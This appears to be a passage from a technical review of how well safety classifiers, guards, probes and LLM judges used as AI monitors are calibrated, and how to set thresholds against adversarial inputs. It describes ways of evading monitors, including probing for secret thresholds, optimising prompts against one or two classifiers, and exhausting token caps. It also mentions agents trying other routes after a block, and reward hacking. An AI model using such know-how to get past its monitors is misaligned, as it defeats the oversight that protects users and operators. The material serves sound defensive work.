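An F1 of 92.8% implies an error rate of at most 13.4%. Overconfidence can therefore account for at most 13.4 of the 34.9 points of calibration error, and underconfidence must account for at least 21.5. WildGuard's correct verdicts would have had an average confidence of no more than about 75%.

This calculation fits the paper's definitions, because the paper measures confidence in the predicted label, using two probabilities that add up to 1. Its appendix also attributes the high ECE on adversarial prompts to "varying levels of uncertainty instead of making overconfident predictions".

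Two other results complicate the underconfidence explanation. First, Liu and colleagues describe one of their corrections as smoothing overconfident scores, which should tend to widen a gap made mostly of underconfidence, but it slightly lowered WildGuard's ECE on these prompts, from 34.9% to 34.3%. Second, the appendix gives miss rates and false-positive rates for the three Llama Guards, and the error rates calculated from them on the seven ordinary prompt datasets are lower than the ECE in 19 of 21 cases. On HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, Llama Guard 2 missed 11.3% but had an ECE of 30.3%, so at least 19 points would have to be underconfidence. That is hard to reconcile with a general finding of overconfidence. The error rates and ECEs may not come from the same set of verdicts, but WildGuard's 34.9% is not a measure of overconfidence in either case.

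The case is stronger for the first Llama Guard, whose ECE on the jailbreak prompts was 69.3%. With two labels, confidence in the chosen one is never below 50%, so underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above 50%. These limits imply that at least 38.6 of the 69.3 points must be overconfidence. For Llama Guard 2, with an ECE of 59.6%, the minimum is 19.2 points.

### Newer guards and unfamiliar formats

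*Safety Reconstructed* tested thirteen guards on seven datasets. Llama Guard 3 had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.5%, WildGuard 10.9%, Llama Guard 4 12.7% and the largest Qwen3Guard 13.8%. The paper's own guard had the lowest, at 8.8%. Most guards compute a score from one verdict word, but this one compares how well it predicts the text when the text is labeled safe and when it is labeled unsafe, so every word contributes to the score.

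Guards with similar ECEs can make very different mistakes. The paper also reports the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the guard gave to the correct label. This penalty grows without limit as the guard's confidence in a wrong verdict approaches 1. Llama Guard 3 had a value of 0.47. Llama Guard 4 had a middling ECE but a value of 1.69, much worse than the 0.69 a monitor would get by giving every item a score of 0.5.

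Part of the problem is that some guards' scores for a response also depend on the prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, and asked each guard to judge only the response. Qwen3Guard flagged the response 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe prompt, and WildGuard 31 points more often. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they replaced responses with a blank space. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16.4% after unsafe ones. A high score on a response may therefore reflect the prompt more than the response.

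Calibration gets much worse when the format is new. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 2% and 9% on ordinary prompts and responses. Its ECE rose to between 39.5% and 49.2% on transcripts of agents using tools and on two benchmarks where the guard has to apply a policy supplied with the input. On the agent transcripts its F1 was under 10%, so it missed nearly all the harm.

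Guards built for these tasks had the same weakness outside their specialty. PolicyGuard had an ECE of 15.2% on the kind of benchmark it was built for and 45.0% on agent transcripts. All six openly available guards that Pham and colleagues tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three new benchmarks. These results are more relevant than any average over chat datasets to a company that uses a chat monitor on agent transcripts.

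Even on a familiar benchmark, the measured ECE can depend heavily on the evaluator's choices. Pham and colleagues report 4.5% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's prompts, while *Safety Reconstructed* reports 28.8% for the same guard on the same prompts. The difference probably comes from how they treated Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", which marks borderline content. *Safety Reconstructed* used the guard's strict mode, which counts this content as unsafe. An overseer who moves the line between safe and unsafe would need to measure calibration again, even if the monitor stays the same.

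### What recalibration achieved

Liu and colleagues tried two main corrections. One, temperature scaling, divides the difference between the two logits by a constant $T$, chosen on labelled examples. In the earlier model of miscalibration, this corrects the slope, with $b = 1/T$ and $a = 0$. It doesn't change how examples are ranked or their verdicts at a threshold of 0.5.

Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. The evaluator gives the guard a blank input, treats any preference for one label as bias, and rescales the scores so that the blank input would get 0.5. This changes $a$ and leaves $b$ at 1. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt.

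The table shows average ECE on prompts, in per cent. The last two columns leave out two datasets that contain only harmful prompts.

| Guard | Original, all seven | Temperature, all seven | Contextual, all seven | Original, five mixed | Contextual, five mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 19.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
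| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 15.2 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 33.7 |

Contextual calibration improves five of the six guards on prompts across all seven datasets, but only two guards on the five datasets that mix safe and harmful prompts, where it nearly doubles WildGuard's error. The other two datasets contain only harmful prompts, so a correction that pushes scores towards "unsafe" is almost certain to help there. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the method works well for prompts therefore depends on those two datasets. WildGuard's ranking as the best-calibrated prompt guard also depends on them, since Aegis Permissive does better on the mixed datasets.

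Temperature scaling had little effect on prompts. On responses, it improved the calibration of eight of the nine guards by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points and worsened MD-Judge's. These results probably understate what temperature scaling can do, because Liu and colleagues chose each temperature on one dataset of 450 prompts and applied it to all the others. When they instead calibrated the first Llama Guard on 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix, its ECE on that dataset's prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%. The temperature chosen on the 450 prompts had reduced it only to 26.0%.

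Scaling with a single temperature can be enough to calibrate a classifier when its original scores are good. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a guard for text and images that outputs only a label. Temperature scaling reduced the guard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Developers can also train guards to be calibrated. Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and agent transcripts. During training, they penalised the guard when its confidence in one version differed from the average probability it gave to the correct label in the other versions, and they penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence. On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, this penalty reduced the average ECE from about 30% to 7.9%. The average ECE was 18.5% with temperature scaling, 15.3% with contextual calibration, and 10.3% with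 Thermometer, which learns to predict a suitable temperature for a new task. The guard was still far from accurate, with F1 scores between 65% and 75%. Its training transcripts were synthetic, and Pham and colleagues caution that real agent systems may vary in ways these did not.

Other attempts to improve calibration left larger errors. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to be less sensitive to changes of wording. This reduced the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless responses, but their ECE remained above 22%. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard's decision was right. The best combination had an average ECE of 20.6% across 13 datasets not used to train the predictors.

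### A simulated model update

Some safety classifiers take as input an embedding, the list of numbers with which a language model represents text, so an update to the language model can change their input even if the classifier stays the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulated such updates with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. It trained a logistic regression on embeddings from Qwen models, then altered the embeddings of the test comments without changing the classifier.

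The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Someone who monitored only average confidence could therefore have missed that the classifier had stopped working.

The paper says that this collapse follows from a change of about 1 degree in the direction of the embedding. Its equations imply a much larger one. The original embedding has a length of 1, and the simulation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. The total length of the noise is about

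$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original embedding, so the angle between the original and noisy embeddings is $\arctan(0.60)$, or about 31 degrees. The one-degree figure would be correct if the noise had a total length of 0.02. At the strongest setting, 0.15 per coordinate, the angle is about 77 degrees and the result is mostly noise.

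The reported result for another simulated update is harder to explain. This update adds the same small vector to every embedding, which changes a linear classifier's score by the same amount for every comment, apart from a slight effect of rescaling the embeddings to length 1. That could push many comments across the threshold, but it should barely change their order, so AUROC should stay close to its original value. Yet the paper reports that AUROC fell to roughly 0.5 here too. Its code may not have matched its equations.

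The paper's theoretical explanation doesn't account for the collapse either. It estimates a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at the point of failure, but noise of that size would put a typical comment on the wrong side of the boundary only about 5% of the time. The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. According to the text, 38.4% of all test comments were confident errors, but at an accuracy of 51.7% that would be 80% of the errors, not 72%. The text also reports that ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6%, while a figure shows it rising from 6.1% to 26.9%.

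The paper also claims that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But it compared a 0.6-billion-parameter model without this training to a 4-billion-parameter model with it, so the difference could be due to size.

The experiment illustrates that high confidence after an update is no evidence that a classifier still works. Logistic regression computes its confidence from an item's distance to the decision boundary, so noise that moves an item far across the boundary can produce a confident error. The experiment doesn't show how often real updates cause this failure, and the paper warns that they may behave differently from its simulation. A developer could check a particular update by running the same labelled comments through the old and new models.

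### Activation probes on datasets they haven't seen

An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a language model's internal state while the model processes a prompt. Probes need little extra computation because the model produces that state anyway. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets.

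When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then held out one dataset at a time, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the held-out dataset. AUROC fell to 0.912. For three other models, it fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

One plausible reason is that probes learn to recognise datasets. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two similar ones, six contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. A probe that could tell company emails from a jailbreak collection would therefore often get the label right without detecting any attack. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source from the Llama model's activations, and it was right 89% of the time. However, datasets with both kinds of prompt also showed a gap, and seven attempts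 to close it either failed or gained less than one percentage point.

This experiment measured ranking, and Fomin did not report ECE for the held-out datasets. The results are still relevant to calibration because the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. A score of 0.3 from the same probe could be strong evidence of an attack in one dataset and weak evidence in another. Recalibration might adjust for that if the overseer knew the input's source.

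Performance on a particular dataset was also hard to predict from average performance. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks on tool-using agents in a held-out dataset. A probe on a small Qwen model caught none of them, although its AUROC on familiar datasets was 0.998.

### Language-model judges and stated probabilities

Developers can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge a transcript and write down a probability. This probability is often called verbalised confidence, and developers don't need the logits to get it. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the confidence of language-model judges significantly overstated how often they were right.

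In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six models for a probability from 0 to 100 that a response involved reward hacking, meaning that it exploited a test or scoring rule without doing the intended task. Across about 5,000 responses, Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC, 0.962, and an accuracy of 93.1%. By the earlier bound, overconfidence could contribute at most 6.9 points to its ECE on this benchmark. For GPT-5 Nano, which had an accuracy of 75.3%, the bound was 24.7 points.

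The same suspicion score meant different things from different judges. At a threshold of 50, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3% of the clean responses, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2%. Quan and colleagues found that GPT-5 Nano's scores were generally too high. An overseer who replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with GPT-5 Nano and kept the same threshold would see false alarms rise about sixteenfold.

The four strongest judges with results on all the sources were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on long transcripts with tool use than on the other data, and the share of reward hacking they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. The additional errors were mostly missed reward hacking. Lower accuracy also raises the judges' maximum possible overconfidence.

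A judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. Fomin gave one Llama model four differently worded prompts for detecting malicious instructions hidden in documents and other data. The share of attacks it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%. With the most sensitive prompt, which told it to act as a security analyst, the model flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

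Asking a judge to reason first doesn't reliably help. Quan and colleagues found that turning reasoning off raised one small Qwen model's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered Qwen Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, when the false-positive rate had to be 1%, the guard whose scores were almost all zero or one kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it caught.

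For judges, as for guards, a recalibration learned on one task may or may not work on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested this. Liu and colleagues' results for guards suggest that an overseer shouldn't assume it will work.

### From benchmarks to live traffic

These measurements come mostly from open models, because outsiders can read their logits. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because they could not interpret the services' scores directly as probabilities. Pham and colleagues could not calculate an ECE for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2, because the companies' interfaces did not provide the probabilities it requires. A company's private monitor may be better or worse calibrated than any of the guards above.

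The mix of items in these datasets also differs from live traffic. ToxicChat, a set of prompts that people sent to an online chatbot, is closer to live traffic than most of them, and 12.7% of its test prompts are toxic. The first Llama Guard missed 53.0% of the toxic prompts and flagged 1.4% of the rest, for an overall error rate of about 8%. If only 0.1% of prompts were toxic and these rates held, the overall error rate would be about 1.5%. Overconfidence could then add no more than about 1.5 points to the ECE, even though the guard would still miss more than half of the toxic prompts.

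Benchmark attacks aren't adapted to the monitor being tested. The jailbreak prompts in Liu and colleagues' test came from an existing collection, and nobody revised them after seeing which ones the nine guards caught. Fomin raises the same concern about held-out datasets, which test how a probe handles unfamiliar data but not how it handles someone trying to defeat it. Results on fixed attacks may therefore understate how many harmful items get low scores in actual use.

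An overseer can measure some of this overconfidence directly by labelling a random sample of live items within each range of scores. The low scores need the most labels. If 300 randomly chosen items with scores below 0.01 are all harmless, the overseer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such items are harmful. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items, all harmless, and reviewers who can recognise disguised attacks that the monitor misses.

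## Setting and resetting thresholds when inputs are adversarial

An overseer who knows how bad each kind of error is and how scores relate to harm can calculate a threshold. In many pipelines, overseers know neither, because confirmed harmful examples are rare and soon out of date, so they start from the share of harmless items they are willing to flag. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) explains that Cisco works this way because malicious traffic changes quickly, while harmless traffic stays comparatively stable.

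### Calibrating on harmless items

To flag 1% of harmless traffic, an engineer runs the monitor on $n$ items that reviewers have confirmed as harmless and finds the score that 1% of them exceed. The threshold needs to be somewhat higher than that score, because the sample may contain unusually few high scores by chance.

*VoteAlign* (2026), a detector of manipulated images, uses an exact rule for this. Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable false-positive rate and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest harmless score, where $k$ is the smallest $r$ for which

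$$\sum_{i=r}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-\alpha)^i \alpha^{n-i} \le \delta$$

The sum is the probability that at least $r$ of the $n$ harmless scores fall below the true cut-off, in which case the $r$-th lowest score would be too low a threshold. The table gives the result for a 1% false-positive rate and 95% confidence, assuming the monitor flags everything that scores above the threshold.

| Harmless items collected | Most that may score above the threshold | Share |
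| --- | --- | --- |
| 299 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% |

With fewer than 299 items, no threshold taken from the sample gives this guarantee.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, prove a simpler bound. If a threshold flags a share $q$ of $m$ harmless calibration items, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true false-positive rate is at most

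$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the second term is 4.3 percentage points, so a threshold that flags 1% of the sample might flag as much as 5.3% of harmless traffic. Reducing that term to half a percentage point takes about 74,000 items. The bound is looser than the exact rule because it holds for every possible threshold at once rather than for a single one.

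Conformal calibration gives a weaker guarantee and needs fewer items. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to monitors for phishing and spam. Each new item gets a p-value based on how many of the $n$ harmless scores are at least as high as its own:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of harmless scores at least as high}}{n+1}$$

The pipeline flags an item if $p \le \alpha$. With 2,000 harmless calibration emails and $\alpha$ at 1%, it flags a new email if no more than 19 of the calibration emails score at least as high. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1% on average over possible calibration samples, but the rate can exceed 1% for a particular sample. When Bista and colleagues used only 100 calibration emails, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. They recommend using at least 1,000.

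These calculations use no harmful items, so they can't limit the miss rate. Bista and colleagues calibrated three monitors to a 1% false-positive target, and all three stayed below it on test emails. A fine-tuned BERT model missed 0.5% of the unwanted emails, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.5% and GPT-4o missed 43.6%. GPT-4o did so badly partly because it returned only ten different scores. Raising its threshold by one step reduced its false-positive rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, but the share of unwanted emails it caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Temperature scaling couldn't help because it changes the scores without separating emails that have the same score. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness in its output produced 105 different scores, and it then caught 73.2% of unwanted emails at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

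An overseer can limit misses by applying the same method to harmful examples. As Ray states, the guarantee then holds only if future harmful items resemble the calibration examples, and an attacker tries to produce items that don't.

### When harmless traffic varies

The false-positive guarantee can also fail, because harmless traffic is only comparatively stable. If the harmless distribution moves by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ (the largest change in the probability of any event), the false-positive rate can rise to $\alpha + \varepsilon$. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on one collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another, its false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%.

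The best threshold for the probes that Fomin tested varied widely between datasets. At the default threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 0.4% of the prompts in one harmless dataset and 17.4% of a collection of company emails. Its miss rate on datasets of attacks ranged from 1.1% to 57.2%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced the overall false-positive rate from 6.8% to 3.7%, but it also reduced the share of hidden instructions that the probe caught in documents and emails from 66.7% to 53.1%. A company with several kinds of traffic therefore has good reason to calibrate a threshold for each, provided that a sender can't choose which threshold applies.

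An unrepresentative calibration sample can also distort the threshold. A sample made up mostly of items the monitor has already passed contains too few high scores, which makes the threshold too low. An attacker who gets harmful items into the sample can make the threshold too high. In the example with 2,000 emails, 20 mislabelled attacks that each score 0.97 would stop the pipeline from flagging anything that scores 0.97 or less.

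Retraining a monitor changes its scores, so an old threshold may no longer give the same false-positive rate. Berlin converts each model's raw scores to a scale based on false-positive rates, so customers can keep their thresholds when the model changes. On held-out data, the actual rate was within 2.3% (relative) of the target for targets from 0.1% to 10%. This keeps the alert volume from harmless traffic steady across versions, but the new version may still miss different attacks than the old one did.

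### How senders respond to a threshold

Research on adversarial classification, which developed around spam filters in the 2000s, treats threshold setting as a game in which the overseer picks a rule and the sender changes the item to get past it. Those changes take effort or make the item less useful. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a sender can lower an item's score by up to 0.2. Harmful items that would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7 now score just below 0.5. To stop them, the overseer has to lower the threshold to 0.3, which also blocks every harmless item that scores between 0.3 and 0.5. Ray similarly adds a robustness margin for attacks of limited strength.

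When harmful items cluster just below the threshold, a higher score no longer always means stronger evidence of harm. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and 200 harmless items a day score between 0.45 and 0.5. If 100 disguised harmful items join them, a third of that band is harmful, which may be a larger share than in the band just above 0.5. Ray points out that a single threshold is the best way to use a score only when the evidence of harm rises with the score. An overseer who notices the cluster can flag that band too, but senders may then aim for lower scores.

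Retuning the threshold on reviewed alerts can let more harmful items through. Suppose reviewers label everything that scores above 0.8, and in March they find 100 harmful items and 100 harmless ones. By April, the senders of 80 harmful items have learned to make them score 0.7. Reviewers now find 20 harmful items and 100 harmless ones, so precision has fallen from 50% to 17%. It fell because the other 80 harmful items now pass unseen. Raising the threshold in response would cut false alarms, but it might also let through some of the 20 that reviewers still catch.

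The April alerts would look the same if those 80 senders had given up. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) makes the same point about counting blocks. Harm that a monitor misses counts as passed traffic, so it doesn't change the number of blocks. To distinguish evasion from a real decline, the overseer needs labels for some of the passed items, for example from random audits.

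An AI agent can also be the sender. After a block, it may try another route to the same goal, so the threshold affects which actions the monitor scores next. Ray shows that transcripts recorded without blocking may then not be enough to work out the error rates with blocking on. An overseer has to run the agent with blocking on to measure them.

### Random and secret thresholds

Drawing the threshold at random makes it harder for a sender to aim just below it. If the pipeline draws a threshold uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6 for each item, an item that scores 0.55 has a 75% chance of being blocked. However, a sender who can submit that item ten times, with a new threshold each time, has a 94% chance of getting it through at least once. To prevent this, the pipeline would have to keep the same threshold for each sender or limit the number of attempts.

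Randomizing the threshold also has drawbacks when nobody is adapting to it. Choosing between two thresholds at random gives the average of their error rates, and a single threshold between them usually does at least as well. Random decisions are also harder to defend. Bista and colleagues tried random draws to separate emails with the same GPT-4o score. The share of unwanted emails caught rose from 56.4% to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions depended on the draw, and two sets of draws disagreed on 7.0% of emails. They kept the fixed rule so that analysts would get the same answer for the same email. A user who appeals a block could reasonably ask for the same consistency.

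A secret threshold avoids this arbitrariness, but each block or pass reveals some information about it. A sender with a copy of the monitor could locate a fixed threshold to within 0.001 in ten tests by halving the possible range each time. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the system.

Neither approach helps much against an attack that pushes scores far below the threshold. Leong used an automated search to alter harmful prompts until a DeBERTa-based safety classifier passed them. In 20 of the 22 cases Leong checked by hand, the score fell from at least 0.95 to 0.01 or less. Any threshold high enough to let ordinary traffic through would have missed those 20 prompts, whether or not the sender knew the threshold.

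### Detecting a change in the scores

Leong's study is also the most detailed test here of automated responses to such changes. The first component is the alarm that compares recent scores with a stored sample. In each of 800 runs, one of four classifiers scored 500 harmless prompts and then 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks from public collections. In 694 runs (86.8%), the alarm went off after the switch and stayed silent on a matching stream with no switch. When it compared the latest 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to go off. The other 106 runs failed because the alarm went off too early, on the unchanged stream, or both, not because it missed a change.

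This change was easy to detect because the traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. In a simulation where only a fixed share of prompts changed, the test detected the change at least 80% of the time only when that share was about 20% or more. A test that accumulates small deviations over time worked when the share was 4%, but took about 930 prompts. In the earlier example, where 0.1% of transcripts are harmful, a window of 100 transcripts usually contains no harmful ones.

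The false-alarm rate also depended on how varied the harmless traffic was, rising from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong used a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Setting the alarm level on a sample of the same mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. An overseer therefore needs to calibrate the alarm, like the threshold, on real traffic.

The alarm on the DeBERTa classifier's scores did worst against prompts that evaded the classifier, which is when it was most needed. Leong fed the classifier 22 such prompts, and the alarm missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Most of the prompts scored about the same as harmless ones, so the distribution of scores hardly changed.

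### Reweighting old data

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt without new labels. It uses conformal prediction to give each item a set of plausible labels, which should include the correct label 90% of the time. If the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither, the system abstains. When traffic changes, the system gives more weight to the old calibration examples that most resemble the new items. To find them, it trains a small classifier to distinguish old items from new ones by their embeddings.

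For three of the four safety classifiers, this step failed without producing an error. Because embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the small classifier could separate the old and new examples almost perfectly. Every old example looked equally unlike the new traffic and got the same minimum weight, so the reweighting did nothing. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the share of Llama Guard 3's label sets that contained the right answer fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it by only 1.5 points.

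Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped on one kind of change, a switch to jailbreak prompts, where it raised Llama Guard 3's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5%. But all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, which is a more drastic change than the method can be expected to handle, so the result is weak evidence about reweighting in general. Still, it gives overseers a simple check to make before trusting the adapted threshold, which is to see whether the weights vary.

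### Asking a second classifier

A second classifier did better against evasion, because the attacker had optimised the prompts against only the first. Of 49 altered prompts that the DeBERTa classifier scored as safe, Llama Guard 3's score differed enough to raise an alarm on 37 (75.5%). Another classifier, Text-Moderation, caught 46, and the two together caught 48. Random text of the same length set off the Llama Guard alarm in 12.2% of cases, so gibberish alone does not explain the alarms.

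Leong set each disagreement alarm at the level that 5% of clean inputs exceed, which would produce about 50,000 alerts on a million harmless transcripts. Asking GPT-4o mini for its own score looks more practical. It flagged 41 of the 49 prompts and 7 of 1,000 harmless ones, but only 31 of the 49 after they were translated into Spanish.

The main objection to relying on a second classifier is that a determined attacker can target both. In a separate test, Leong optimised prompts against two versions of the same classifier, with full access to each. Of the 13 prompts that both versions had originally flagged, 6 ended with low scores from both. A second low score is therefore little extra evidence that a prompt is safe if the sender could have tested it against both classifiers.

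### Missing scores

Reasoning monitors that run out of tokens return no score, and a token cap that works on ordinary traffic may fail on attacks. With OpenAI's o3 as the monitor, Leong found that half of simple harmless prompts got a valid score with a cap of 46 tokens. For harmful prompts with adversarial text added, reaching half took a cap of 117. The fitted curves imply that a cap of 60 tokens would give a valid score for about 92% of the harmless prompts and only 6% of the attacks. The attacks were also longer, so the reason for the gap isn't clear. Fomin had to leave a judge that reasoned before answering out of the comparison because it ran out of space on every adversarial input.

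When a monitor returns an empty reply, the outcome depends on the default score. Leong's software scored empty replies as 1, which made several models appear to rate everything unsafe. With a default of 0, it would have passed every attack that caused an empty reply by using up the token allowance.

Overseers should treat a missing score as evidence of an attack. At the 60-token cap, an empty reply is about 11 times as likely for one of these attacks as for a harmless prompt. If such attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, an unscored item has about a 1.1% chance of being one. An overseer who can't retry should block the item if letting an attack through is more than about 87 times as bad as blocking a harmless prompt. Retrying with a larger cap is usually better, since the three reasoning models Leong tested returned a valid score at least 99% of the time with 500 tokens.

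### Estimating when the monitor is wrong

Another approach is to train a small model to predict the monitor's mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu do this with probes that read a safety classifier's internal state. One probe checks "safe" verdicts for missed harm, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts for false alarms. If a probe estimates that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

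Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. The change in the share of harmless items blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 points to a rise of 7.0. The probes were trained on a language model's judgements of what the deployer's policy forbade, and those judgements also determined which items counted as missed. Agreement with human labels rose in three of the six classifier-dataset combinations, fell in two and changed little in the other.

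The same estimates can serve as an alarm, since a rise in likely mistakes suggests that something has changed. Sandoval and Topcu held out ten categories of harm from the probes' training and gradually added each to the traffic. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of items. This was before scores had changed by 20%, but an attack of that size would still be very large for a service where harm is rare. Nobody in the experiment was trying to fool the probes, and a sender with access to them could optimise against them.

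More complicated error estimates aren't always better. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared ways of predicting an image classifier's mistakes on ordinary images. The classifier's own confidence spotted errors with an AUROC of 0.923, against 0.822 for a distance measure of how unusual the image looked internally. Combining the two gave 0.881, worse than confidence alone. With 250 labelled images, neither the distance measure nor the combination could guarantee an error rate below 5% on the images it accepted. The guarantee had to cover 315 possible rules at once, so even a rule that made no errors needed to accept at least 171 of the 250 images to meet it. These results come from one training run without any attacks. Confidence is a sensible signal when the inputs are familiar, but evasion attacks manipulate it.

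### What to do while the monitor is suspect

A pipeline needs a default for items that arrive while its monitor is down or under suspicion. It can pass them (fail open), block them (fail closed), fall back on another check, or hold them until the monitor works again. The table compares these options for an invented outage that affects 10,000 transcripts, with losses measured in false alarms. A miss counts as 300 false alarms, and a delay as a twentieth of one. The fallback check misses 20% of harmful transcripts and flags 1% of harmless ones, while the restored monitor misses 5% and flags 5%.

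| Default | Ordinary outage, 10 harmful items | Outage that attackers exploit, 200 harmful items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass everything | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Block everything | 9,990 | 9,800 |
| Use the fallback | 700 | 12,100 |
| Hold, then score | 1,150 | 3,990 |

The fallback is the best option in an ordinary outage, but if attackers exploit the outage, it misses enough attacks to be worse than blocking everything. A pipeline that fails open also gives attackers a reason to cause an outage.

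Failing closed has the strongest formal backing, because in Ray's model blocking an action never turns a safe history into an unsafe one. But that model leaves out delays, retries and other side effects of a block. Failing closed also lets anyone who can set off the alarm shut down the service. If a shift alarm has a false-alarm rate near the 23.4% that Leong measured on mixed traffic, blocking everything at each alarm would be hard to sustain. Failing closed makes more sense for single items, such as an irreversible action whose score is still missing after a retry.

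A fallback needs its own threshold, calibrated before the emergency, and it should have different weaknesses from the main monitor. In Leong's cost test, GPT-4.1 as a second check cost about 22 cents per 1,000 prompts and typically took 1.2 seconds. People can also be the fallback, but they cost much more. Bista and colleagues advise full human review while a new monitor is still collecting calibration data. Even in normal operation, they suggest sending an email to an analyst, or applying a stricter response, when the email's p-value is 10% or less. For a team with 50,000 harmless emails a day, that allows up to 5,000 unnecessary interventions daily.

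Slowing down suits actions that can wait, such as a payment or a file deletion. It also limits how often a sender can probe the threshold or resend a blocked item. But the delay helps only if the held items then get a better check. If attackers have learned to evade a monitor that is running normally, the items will get the same low scores an hour later, so the pipeline has to send them to a different check.

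Leong's suggested response table recommends escalating when the main classifier's score is low and the second classifier's is high, and blocking or escalating if the shift alarm has also gone off. It leaves out a case that is easy to miss, in which the alarm has gone off but both scores are low, possibly because both classifiers have been fooled. In that case, an overseer could let reversible actions through and quickly label a sample. Irreversible actions should wait for the labels.

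Before returning to normal, the overseer should test any repair on labelled items that weren't used to make it. Sandoval and Topcu accept new probes only if the share of harm caught and the share of harmless items blocked both stay close to their levels before the change. Otherwise they collect more labels, up to a fixed budget, and then retrain the classifier. Updating the probes was enough in 79 of 100 simulated episodes. Their system then resets the alarm using traffic that includes the new kind of harm at the rate that set it off. A later alarm therefore means that something has changed again, but the first attack may still be under way even if the alarm doesn't go off again.

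## Choosing which cases go to a human reviewer

Most of these repairs need people to label items, and a review team can label only a small share of the traffic. Overseers usually choose that share by acting automatically on extreme scores and sending the uncertain middle to a person. For example, a pipeline might pass everything that scores below 0.2, block everything above 0.8 and queue the rest for review. This rule comes from almost seventy years of research on classifiers that can decline to answer. It works well only if the scores are right.

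### From rejecting to deferring

C. K. Chow proposed the reject option for character-recognition machines in 1957 and analysed it further in 1970. The machine may decline to classify an item at a fixed cost $c$, while a wrong answer costs 1. The objective is to minimise

$$\text{error rate} + c \times \text{rejection rate}$$

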